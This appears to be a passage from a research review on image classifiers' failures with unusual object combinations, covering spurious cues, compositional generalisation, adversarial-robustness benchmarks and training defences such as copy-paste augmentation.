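Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks also just add up evidence from separate patches by masking patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds, masking all the patches together changes a class's score by the sum of the separate changes. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy (79.4%, down from 90.1%) when they scrambled pictures into textures that preserved local features but destroyed overall shapes. Deeper networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so "bag of features"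 only partly described the best classifiers even in 2019.

Vision transformers, now common, let distant patches exchange information in every layer. They could in principle keep track of which evidence belongs to which object, but they don't always use this information well. Bersch and colleagues found transformer errors where the object was detectable in many patches but missing from the answer. In these cases, the right class was among the top five 98.7% of the time and typically came second. In the last layer, the patches' support for the object grew while the summary used for the answer moved away from it.

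The patches supporting the runner-up usually formed a compact cluster, while those supporting the wrong answer were more scattered. Bersch and colleagues used a rule based on this difference to reorder the top answers. It corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, and the same settings also raised accuracy in the other transformers they tried. The location of the evidence therefore seems to provide useful information that the networks don't use in their final answers.

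The idea that networks add up evidence is consistent with the whale case, where the sea and the baseball both raise the score for "shark". It is also consistent with the elephant case, since pooling in a detector can mix the features of neighbouring objects. But it doesn't explain why a baseball counts as evidence for a shark.

### One feature for unrelated things

Adding is harmless if the things being added don't interfere. Suppose a network represents a scene as the sum of one vector for the whale and one for the ball, and scores "shark" with a third vector, w:

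score for shark = w · (whale + ball) = w · whale + w · ball

If the ball's vector is perpendicular to w, the last term is zero and the ball doesn't affect the shark's score. If the two vectors overlap, as they do when one feature responds to both stitching and teeth, every baseball adds to the shark's score.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that something like this separation is necessary under certain conditions. The conditions are that a linear classifier, after learning from some combinations of concepts, recognises the same concepts in all other combinations, and that it gives the same probabilities whichever suitable set of combinations it learned from. Under standard training, the network must then represent a scene as a sum of one vector per concept, with different concepts varying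 in perpendicular directions.

CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of large vision models, have this structure only in part, and models with more of it do better on unseen combinations. The proof covers only concepts with two possible values, and it requires classifiers to give exactly the same probabilities after different training, which real classifiers will never do. The framework also leaves out which property belongs to which object, so a network could meet its conditions and still confuse a red ball on a blue chair with a blue ball on a red one.

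Some superposition is unavoidable in a layer with 512 units, which has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Mixed features are also weakly linked to ordinary errors. Mu and Andreas found that their scene classifier tended to be more accurate on images that activated neurons with well-fitting descriptions. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between neurons.

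Shared features are the best explanation for the baseball, the igloo and the label on the apple, but not for the noodles.

### Cues that merely accompany the right answer

Backgrounds are the best-studied spurious cue. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle". They cut out the main object in each test picture and pasted it onto the background of another picture, from either the same class or a random one. Both versions have cut edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background, not the pasting.

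A ResNet-50 trained on only the nine classes classified 89.9% of objects correctly on backgrounds from the right class and 75.6% on random backgrounds, a gap of 14.3 points. The gap was 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained only on backgrounds scored about 40% to 50% on ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for random guessing.

Deliberately chosen backgrounds caused far more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the many backgrounds tried made the classifier answer with the background's class. Some single backgrounds worked on many objects. One from an insect photograph made the classifier label up to 52% of the other objects "insect".

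Xiao and colleagues also showed that the training data causes this reliance. When they trained a network on pictures whose random backgrounds no longer predicted the label, the gap almost disappeared. Researchers have rarely run such a test for the other causes. The noodles and the blue water, for example, are plausible cases of spurious correlation, but nobody has reported retraining those networks on data without the correlation.

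Newer networks also use backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues removed the object from 1,137 photographs and filled the hole with more background. Six representative models, including transformers and CLIP, still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance.

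Spurious correlations are a poor explanation for the baseball and the igloo, because the training photographs presumably seldom show baseballs with sharks or igloos with clean rooms. They also don't explain why a detector can stop detecting a cup when an elephant appears elsewhere in the room.

### What the scene leads a model to expect

Expectations come from the same statistics as background cues, but they can affect the answer differently. Noodles make a network more likely to report an object that isn't there, while an office can make it less likely to recognize a train that is. Using such expectations isn't necessarily a mistake. Xiao and colleagues found that their standard classifier got about 35% of the test pictures right only with the help of the background.

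Expectations are hard to separate from the adding of evidence. The odds calculation for the train multiplies two numbers, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log odds after looking = log strength of the evidence + log odds before looking

A network that only adds up scores from patches could therefore behave the same way, with each patch of office furniture lowering the score for "train". Changing the expectation while keeping the picture the same can distinguish such a network from one that relies on expectations. Adding solved examples to the prompt of a large vision-language model changed the expectation in this way and made the model much more accurate on strange images. A fixed sum over the picture's patches would have given the same answers as before, so the prompt can at least partly change these models' expectations.

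The effect also depends on the scene. In experiments by Bersch and colleagues, most backgrounds lowered accuracy more as the object became less related to them, but a smaller group had the opposite effect. Natural scenes did most of the harm, while human-made surroundings more often helped. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. That may explain why an office would do less harm than a forest, but it is a weaker explanation of why an office would help.

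Learned associations between objects and their usual settings best explain the missed train, and may help explain why a detector misses an elephant in a living room. They can't explain why it misses the cup, because cups are common in living rooms. The errors in the elephant scene therefore have at least two causes, and a remedy for one might not fix the other.

### Why more photographs are not enough

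The obvious remedy is to collect training pictures of the missing combinations, but there are too many of them. With 1,000 kinds of object:

- the number of pairs is 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500
- the number of triples is 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. If every image showed exactly two kinds of object and the pairs were evenly spread, each pair would appear two or three times. If every image showed three kinds, only about one triple in 130 would appear.

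Crowded photographs help cover more combinations, since one with ten kinds of object contains 45 pairs and 120 triples. But some combinations appear far more often than others, and thousands of pictures of a dog with a ball don't cover a dog with a microscope. Even a collection of 400 million images, which could cover every triple twice, is too small to cover the combinations of four. There are about 41 billion of those, not counting differences in position, size or setting.

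Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, looked at which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Most possible pairs were missing, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

More pictures of the same kind also do little to stop a network from relying on the wrong cue. When Xiao and colleagues varied the size of a training set sixteenfold, accuracy rose with more data, but the accuracy gap between images with matching and random backgrounds stayed almost the same. The gap was smaller for their network trained on all of ImageNet, but they could not fully explain why. Using finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, so some other difference in the data may matter more.

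The counting argument shows that a network has to recognise new combinations from their familiar parts, which researchers call *compositional generalisation*. It doesn't show that networks must fail on them, since people haven't seen most triples either.

### When knowing the parts is enough

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, worked out conditions under which a network is guaranteed to generalize to new combinations. In their example, a network receives the position, shape, size and colour of two simple objects as numbers and has to draw them, which is the reverse of recognition.

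They write the picture as

f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the properties of the two shapes, φ₁ and φ₂ draw each shape separately, and C combines the drawings, for instance by putting one in front of the other. A network that fits the training pictures perfectly will also draw every new combination correctly if, apart from some technical assumptions about smoothness and a known starting point:

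- it has the same structure as the formula, with the correct C built in
- every version of each shape appears somewhere in the training data
- the training pictures vary enough to reveal every part of each shape, even if the other shape sometimes hides it

The proof is easiest to follow if C adds the two drawings. Changing z₁ while keeping z₂ fixed then changes only the first drawing, so the training pictures show how φ₁ responds to every property, and the same is true of φ₂. Once the network has learned both functions correctly, it has learned everything it needs for a new combination.

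In the experiment, one shape stayed nearly fixed in each training picture while the other varied. An ordinary network reproduced familiar kinds of picture well, with an R² of 0.948, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture. Over all combinations, its R² was −0.500. A network with the structure built in scored 0.957 on familiar kinds of picture and 0.951 over all combinations. When the shapes always overlapped so much that parts of one stayed hidden, even the structured network's score fell to 0.589.

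So a network can train on every part, fit its training data almost perfectly and still fail on new combinations of those parts. But the theorem doesn't show that the built-in structure is necessary, and one version of the network worked even though it broke the third condition. The guarantee is also hard to apply to photographs, because nobody gives a classifier a list of the objects' properties, and real objects combine through shadows, reflections and contact as well as overlap.

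### More data or more combinations?

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary networks learn to recombine parts once they are large enough. Uselis and colleagues tested this in 2025 with combinations of two properties, such as a digit's colour and identity. In one test, each property had three values, and a ResNet-50 was trained on six of the nine combinations, two for each value. It was almost perfect on those six, but its accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78% on the other three.

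They then gave the network four times as many pictures with only one combination for each value, and accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%. This is an extreme test, because if every 3 is red and every 7 is green, no number of such pictures can show the network whether to name the digit by its shape or its colour. It would need pictures of other combinations, such as a green 3.

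Training on more combinations worked much better. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near chance when training covered less than 10% of the grid, 60% to 80% at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most of the datasets when training covered more than three-quarters. As coverage grew, the network's features also came closer to a sum of separate, perpendicular parts. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) likewise reports that the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the number of pictures for image generators.

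Training on three-quarters of all combinations is infeasible when there are a thousand kinds of object. But Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value are enough if the features already have the additive structure and the parts' vectors are sufficiently independent. CLIP and DINO fall between these two cases. With two combinations per value, simple classifiers built on their features recognised some properties in new combinations more than 90% of the time, but recognised other properties much less often.

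Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) are more optimistic in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of artificial tasks, each a mixture of a few modules from a larger set, and trained networks with no special structure on them. With larger networks and more training tasks, the networks succeeded on mixtures they had never seen. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks, as the counting argument requires.

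This disagreement is partly about words. Redhardt and colleagues use "more data" to mean more distinct mixtures, which would count as diversity in the 2025 study of grids. Both studies found that the training set has to cover the possibilities well. In the artificial tasks, networks failed if some modules never appeared with the rest, and did worse if a few modules were rare.

The findings still differ on how much coverage is enough. The artificial tasks are probably easier in one respect, because they specify which modules are present, directly or through a description or examples, whereas a classifier has to find the objects in the pixels. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) is less optimistic, arguing that scale alone has not solved the problem, because accuracy still drops on unseen combinations.

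The best evidence for optimism about real photographs comes from Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They searched CLIP models' training data for the objects in two standard sets of captioned photographs, then picked out the test items whose objects had each appeared in training but never all together. CLIP had to rank the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, among its ten best matches.

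It found photographs for new combinations about as well as for familiar ones, and captions only slightly less well. Its success depended on how often it had seen each object, averaged as a geometric mean:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears a million times in the training data and another appears 100 times, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of the rare object would raise it as much as adding nine million of the common one. On this account, the most efficient way to improve recognition of new combinations is to collect more pictures of rare objects, without trying to cover the combinations.

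This is good evidence that CLIP largely learns about objects separately, but the test is easier than most of the cases in the table. CLIP can often find the right photograph by matching only one or two of the objects. The definition of a new combination is also loose, since it includes any set of objects that never all appeared together, even if every pair did. By that standard, 89% to 98% of the items in the caption-finding test were new, mainly because photographs contain many background objects.

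The combinations were also plausible, since they came from ordinary photographs. A model can handle a new but sensible group of objects and still miss a train in an office, because the sensible group doesn't conflict with the scene. Repeating the retrieval test with unlikely pairs, and with wrong captions that name only one of the two objects correctly, would show how much of CLIP's success carries over to the harder cases.

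## What robustness benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Most benchmarks for adversarial robustness test a classifier on changes far smaller than a pasted object. A patch 56 pixels square in a picture 224 pixels square covers 3,136 of the 50,176 pixels, or 6.25%. Each pixel has three colour values, so the patch changes 9,408 numbers. If a typical change is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then

L2 size = 0.3 × √9,408 ≈ 29

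A common L2 limit for pictures of this size is 3, about a tenth of the patch's L2 distance. To fit within that limit at the same contrast, the patch would have to shrink to about 33 pixels, less than a six-by-six square. The usual L-infinity limit for ImageNet is 4/255, or about 0.016, and a change of 0.3 is 19 times as large. A smaller patch would still exceed this limit, because L-infinity measures only the largest change to any pixel value.

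All the pictures within the limit form a *ball* around the original. For some defences, researchers can supply a *certificate*, a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. The patched picture lies far outside the ball, so the certificate does not cover it, though the classifier may still get it right.

Lp distance can also be large when an image looks almost the same. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting most images sideways by one pixel is a large change by any Lp norm, although few people would notice it.

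### What a real attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences, in which the attacker nearly always receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered picture to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. A subtle change may help an attacker avoid detection for longer, but if it fails, the attacker can usually try a bigger one.

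Papers on defences often use the example of a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. The car has to cope with these recombinations even if nobody attacks it.

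Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of freedom that an attacker might have. The last column of the table places recombinations among them.

| What the attacker may supply | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Recombinations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A given picture with a change nobody can detect | None found | None |
| A given picture with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match | A baseball beside a whale, an elephant in a living room, a label on an apple |
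| Anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement | A leaf on a traffic sign, a snack held so that a gun detector reacts |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement | A generated picture of a dog that CLIP classifies as a deer |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | A traffic cone on a taxi's bonnet |

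The cone is an awkward example because the car may not have mislabelled anything. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that if a system can be attacked more easily without a labelling error, research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about its security.

Accidents such as the Tempe crash fall outside the scheme because they have no attacker. The closest category is what Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary input wrong. They show how easy this can be with "Not Hotdog", a phone app for checking whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People on Twitter fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

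### Why researchers still use small changes

Lp limits make results precise and repeatable. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, tests entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records a lower score if a stronger attack finds more errors. Four of the defences on its main CIFAR-10 list classify less than 2% of pictures correctly under attack, a weakness that would be much harder to see without a common test.

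The ranking also shows progress. An ordinary classifier on the list gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and none under attack. The 2017 defence by Mądry and colleagues gets 44.04% right under attack, and the leading entry, from 2024, gets 73.71%.

A small-change test is also a sensible minimum, because two pictures that look the same to a person should get the same label, whatever one believes about attackers. A model that fails the test has a definite fault, but passing is weak evidence of how it handles larger changes. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the test and is one of Gilmer's co-authors, had intended it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions instead optimise the measure directly and do not seem to carry over.

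Researchers tested the defence that Mądry and colleagues had built for handwritten digits, which was then the best available. Changing only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, reduced its accuracy to 0%, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a straight line at a random angle across a digit also fooled it, typically within six attempts. Robustness can also fail to carry over from one norm to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across norms, averaged over ten leading CIFAR-10 defences.

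### What the defences cost on ordinary pictures

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings and compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The table gives the averages. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Pictures | Limit | Models | Right, unaltered | Right, under attack | Difference from ordinary model, unaltered |
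|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

Two of the 98 models in the first row had no baseline. For about half of the others in the table, Bunzel had to use a related design as the baseline, but all 30 ImageNet comparisons use an exactly matching design.

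The last column matters for recombinations because a model that makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures is more vulnerable to the test set attack. Whether the defence is worth its cost depends on how often attackers turn up:

break-even share = accuracy lost on ordinary pictures / (accuracy lost on ordinary pictures + accuracy gained under attack)

With the ImageNet averages, and assuming that the ordinary model gets nothing right under attack, the break-even share is 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%. The average defence raises overall accuracy only if more than 15% of the pictures come from attackers who stay within the limit. Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar comparison for another defence, with a break-even share of 7.1%. For attackers who paste in baseballs, the gain in accuracy is unknown and could be zero or negative, so the calculation cannot justify the defence.

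### Benchmarks with other kinds of change

Several well-known benchmarks include image changes that aren't bounded by an Lp norm. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C corrupts images but keeps the same objects and surroundings, so a classifier can do well on it without being tested on unusual combinations.

ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues released in 2019, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Some of them probably show objects that rarely appear together, but others are hard because of an unusual angle or a misleading background, and the score does not separate these causes. The selection also reflects the weaknesses of ResNet-50 in particular.

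A model can score well on ImageNet-A and still do badly on recombinations. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it reported that the best version classified 77% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, compared with about 3% for a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet. But in the sticky-note test, the same version of CLIP usually classified the image by the written word rather than the object.

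ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing new combinations of objects. People photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions about which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 photographs often show objects in unusual places or positions, and classifiers' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on them than on ImageNet. However, each photograph is about one object, and nobody chose a second object for its effect on the first. The settings are also all domestic, so ObjectNet has no combinations like a train in an office.

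Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues designed the benchmark ImageNet-UA to test defences against attacks not used in training. It includes 18 new attacks outside the Lp family, such as adversarially placed snow and elastic warping. The benchmark is a better test of whether a defence generalises, and it still allows an automatic search for the worst case. But every attack distorts a photograph or overlays a pattern on it, and none adds another ordinary object.

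ORIC-Bench tests recombinations directly by showing objects in unlikely scenes, but it uses a fixed set of existing photographs and does not search for a model's worst failures. None of these benchmarks both tests unusual groups of objects and searches for such failures.

### Do Lp-robust models cope better?

A model that resists small changes might still handle recombinations better than an ordinary one, for instance because it has learned features closer to the ones people use. The evidence for this is mixed and mostly indirect.

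In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers on pictures far outside the perturbation ball. For each pair of classifiers, they adjusted the input to BigGAN until one classifier labeled the picture a lion, for example, and the other labeled it a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures from four classifiers and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

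Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Much of the classifiers' low agreement with people follows from the study's design. The two classifiers targeted by each picture disagree about it, so a person who sides with one rejects the other, and the average across all four has to be 50%. Reznik and colleagues point out that one classifier could still have done well at the others' expense, but they found that none did.

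The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A classifier's accuracy under an Lp attack did not correlate significantly with how often it agreed with people. A higher RobustBench ranking is therefore a poor reason to expect more human-like answers on strange pictures, at least among models that are already robust.

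The experiment did not include ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it doesn't show that robust training is useless or harmful. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small pictures in which people tended to agree with a robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The generated pictures also blend features of two classes, whereas a recombination contains intact objects.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested twenty adversarially trained classifiers on five sets of pictures, including ObjectNet and the swapped backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues. They found that these classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, which suggests that Lp training can make a model worse at recognizing objects in unusual settings. The result does not settle what happens when a second object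 appears, as with the baseball.

### A contest with no limit on the picture

In 2018, researchers from Google and OpenAI proposed a contest that would have allowed almost any recombination of objects. The task in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* was to tell birds from bicycles, which people find very easy. Attackers could submit any picture, including photographs and 3D renderings. Brown and Olsson (2018) explain in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that attackers could also submit composites made with image-editing software.

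The rules tried to make the defender's job possible:

- A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It could abstain on every picture from an attacker, but had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary ones.
- Attackers could inspect the whole model, including the code used to train it.
- A single confident mistake broke the defence, provided that all the human judges agreed on what the picture showed.
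- The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money. The other half was for attackers.
- Each new defence had to withstand every attack that earlier entrants had submitted.

The organisers ruled out images of a bird riding a bicycle as ambiguous, which excluded the most obvious combination of the two classes. They would presumably have allowed a bird surrounded by bicycle bells and spoked umbrellas.

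Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made small pixel changes and the third shifted and rotated the picture. The organisers warned that many "uninteresting" defences might beat these attacks but fail against others.

An ordinary ResNet got 1.6% and 4.0% of pictures right under the two pixel attacks, according to the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page. The scoring lets a model abstain on a fifth of the pictures. In January 2019, a team entered a version of TRADES, a defence against small changes introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). TRADES trains a classifier to be accurate on ordinary pictures and to give similar answers for all pictures within a small distance of each one. The team's model scored 95.0% on the hardest attack and at least 99.5% on the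 others. That December, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a model that scored 100% on everything.

The full contest seems never to have opened. In a note from April 2020, copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers write that they are checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing the contest. The last change to the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* code came that September, and a listing updated in December 2025 shows nothing newer. The organisers give no reason on any of these pages.

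The warm-up showed that defences can beat known attacks on a two-class task, but the harder challenge of withstanding arbitrary pictures for 90 days remained untested. Even a winning model might have been of limited use, because it could have abstained whenever a scene looked unusual. Abstaining is acceptable in a contest, but it would leave a self-driving taxi stuck in the road, like the ones with cones on their bonnets.

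### No agreed worst case

For small changes, researchers at least agree on what to measure. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a model gets right under every change within a set limit. Finding the worst change exactly is computationally intractable in general, and Gilmer and colleagues note that later attacks showed 18 published defences to be weaker than their makers had reported. Still, better attacks bring estimates closer to the true robust accuracy.

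No fixed distance from the original photograph defines which recombinations a benchmark should test. One laboratory might try 1,000 household objects in the corners of each photograph, and another might try a million objects at any size and position. They would get different but valid scores for the same model.

A larger search also makes every model look worse. Suppose that each object has the same independent chance p of fooling a model on a given photograph. The chance that at least one of k objects succeeds is

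1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares two imaginary models, one of which is ten times as reliable as the other.

| Objects tried | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | More than 99.9% |

The difference between the two models is clear at 1,000 objects, but at 100,000 both appear to fail completely. Real curves would probably rise more slowly because real objects are not independent. A model that fails on a baseball, for example, will often fail on a tennis ball too. Even so, a worst-case score means little without the size of the search.

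Labels are a further difficulty because people have to check them. This is affordable for a modest test. The 64 participants in the study by Reznik and colleagues earned $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $256 in total, which is 25 cents for ten judgements of one picture. At that rate, checking every picture in a search as large as SNAFUE's, with 15,000 trials for each of 5,000 pairs of classes, would cost about $19 million. A benchmark can avoid most of this cost by asking people to check only the apparent failures.

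A fixed set of pictures would make scores comparable again, but it could include only a tiny fraction of possible combinations. Developers could also train on similar pictures, and their models might then improve on the test without improving on other combinations. Gilmer and colleagues suggest reserving whole families of changes for testing. For recombinations, this could mean reserving certain objects, pairs of objects or settings.

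### What a usable benchmark would report

A useful score would separate the effect of the combination from the effect of editing the picture. For the whale, this would require at least four versions of each photograph: the original, one with a plain disc, one with an object that often appears at sea, and one with a baseball. The three additions should be the same size and in the same place. If accuracy falls as much with the disc as with the baseball, the benchmark is measuring the model's robustness to hidden or edited areas.

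The benchmark should then report two error rates. One would come from combinations drawn at random by a published procedure, to show how a model does without an attacker. Weighting the combinations by how often they occur in, say, street scenes would make this rate more relevant to a particular product. The other would come from a search, reported at several sizes, such as the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 objects. A single worst-case figure would not show the difference between the two imaginary models.

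Each scene should have a list of acceptable answers. For detectors and vision-language models, the benchmark should count missed objects, wrong names and invented objects separately, because a car that misses a pedestrian needs a different fix from one that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there. It should also report how often people give an acceptable answer for the same pictures and how often they agree with each other. If people agree only 81% of the time, as in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, no model can be expected to agree with each of them 95% of the time.

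When a model can abstain, a benchmark should also report what share of ordinary scenes and what share of unusual scenes the model answers. A model that answers 98% of ordinary scenes and 5% of unusual ones would look excellent if the benchmark counted only its confident mistakes.

The organisers would have to regularly replace most of the test with new objects and settings, keeping a small part unchanged so that results from different years remain comparable. They could publish the old pictures and let other researchers check the labels. The bird-or-bicycle contest similarly planned to publish its attacks every week.

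## Defences and what each would have to cover

The failures so far suggest four requirements for a defence:

- It has to work on combinations that nobody listed. There are too many pairs for any list of known bad ones to be complete.
- It has to keep useful context. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), the scene distracted vision-language models from objects that didn't belong but clearly helped them identify objects that did.
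- It has to leave correct answers about the added object alone. "Baseball" is a fair answer once the ball is large, and a car must react to a pedestrian who steps into an empty street.
- It has to hold up when the attacker knows the defence and can keep trying objects until one gets through.

None of the defences below meets all four, but they fall short in different places.

### Pasting objects into the training pictures

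The most direct remedy is to create the missing combinations. Simple Copy-Paste, a 2021 method for training detectors, cuts objects out of some training photographs, pastes them into others at random and adds them to the labels. CutMix, a similar method for classifiers, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and splits the label by area. If a rectangle from a baseball photograph covers 8% of a whale photograph, the label becomes 92% "grey whale" and 8% "baseball". Any probability the classifier gives to "great white shark" then counts as an error.

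Pasting objects into training pictures makes it easy to cover pairs of classes. A training run that passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures 90 times, pasting one random object into each picture each time, would produce about 115 million scenes, or roughly 230 for every pair of classes. With two pasted objects per picture, the same run would cover each group of three classes less than once on average.

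Gairola and colleagues tested several such methods on the typical and atypical scenes described earlier. They also designed a rule that pastes unlikely partners more often. If *a* is the largest object in a photograph, the rule picks a pasted object *j* with a probability proportional to

exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2)

NPMI again measures how typical a pair is. The rule gives pairs that never appear together the minimum value of −1, which makes them nearly six times as likely to be chosen as pairs that appear together as often as chance predicts. The researchers used this rule only in a late stage of training, which also included some generated scenes with unlikely partners. They then averaged the resulting network's weights with those of the network they had started from.

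The table gives average precision for a small version of the detector Co-DINO. X-Paste is a form of copy-paste that also uses generated objects, and Mosaic stitches several training pictures into one.

| Training | Real photographs, typical | Real photographs, atypical | Generated scenes, typical | Generated scenes, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.2 | 44.0 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Mosaic | 46.1 | 39.7 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
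| Simple Copy-Paste | 53.2 | 44.2 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| Simple Copy-Paste with the rule | 54.0 | 45.5 | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| X-Paste | 52.0 | 43.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| X-Paste with the rule | 52.1 | 43.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 |

The gap alone can be a misleading measure of a defence. Mosaic has the smallest gap on real photographs, 6.4 points, only because it made the detector worse on both kinds of scene.

The other methods kept scores on typical scenes roughly level or raised them, so the detector could still use context. But they helped far more on generated scenes than on real photographs, where the gap shrank from 9.2 points to 8.5 at best. This may be partly because the generated training data resembles the generated test data. That resemblance can't explain all of the difference, because after X-Paste with the rule, a classifier built on DINOv3 improved from 67.5 to 95.5 on atypical generated scenes but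 only from 89.7 to 94.6 on typical ones, which have the same visual style. In real photographs, objects in unusual combinations may also be smaller or partly hidden, which pasting wouldn't fix.

The same experiments don't settle whether the gains extend to unseen pairs. On scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO's training photographs, the DINOv3 classifier's score rose from 62.6 to 95.0 with X-Paste and to 96.1 with the rule added. But random pasting creates many of those pairs, and the rule is designed to favour them, so the classifier may well have trained on them. A clean test would also keep some pairs out of the pasted images. There is some reason to expect gains on unseen pairs, since in Uselis and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on most combinations of two properties usually handled the rest well.

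Pasting offers no guarantee against an attacker, who can search the retrained network for whatever still works.

### Training on failures that a search found

One can also train the network on the pictures that fool it, instead of pasting at random. Casper and colleagues tried this for five pairs of similar classes, including grey whale and great white shark. For each pair and each type of attack, they made 1,024 pictures, split evenly between the two classes, and altered half of them with the attack. Without the unaltered half, the network could learn to classify pictures by whether they contained a patch. They then trained the network to choose between the two classes.

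Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average. For patches alone, the average gain was 60 points, with 38 for the whale and the shark and 69 for scuba divers and snorkels.

The largest gains probably came partly from learning the two-class task itself. A gain of 69 points means that the network started at 31% or less. If it had classified all the unaltered pictures correctly, it would have started at 50% or more even if every altered picture had fooled it, so it must have misclassified many unaltered pictures too. The researchers report no results for other classes or for natural objects, so the experiment provides little evidence about combinations outside the training set.

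SNAFUE could supply natural objects for the same purpose, but *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* proposes this use without testing it.

### Rewarding right answers about unlikely objects

Large vision-language models need a different kind of training, because they answer in sentences. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the kind used in ORIC-Bench, half of them with the answer "yes" and half with "no". They drew the questions from COCO's training photographs, none of which are in the benchmark.

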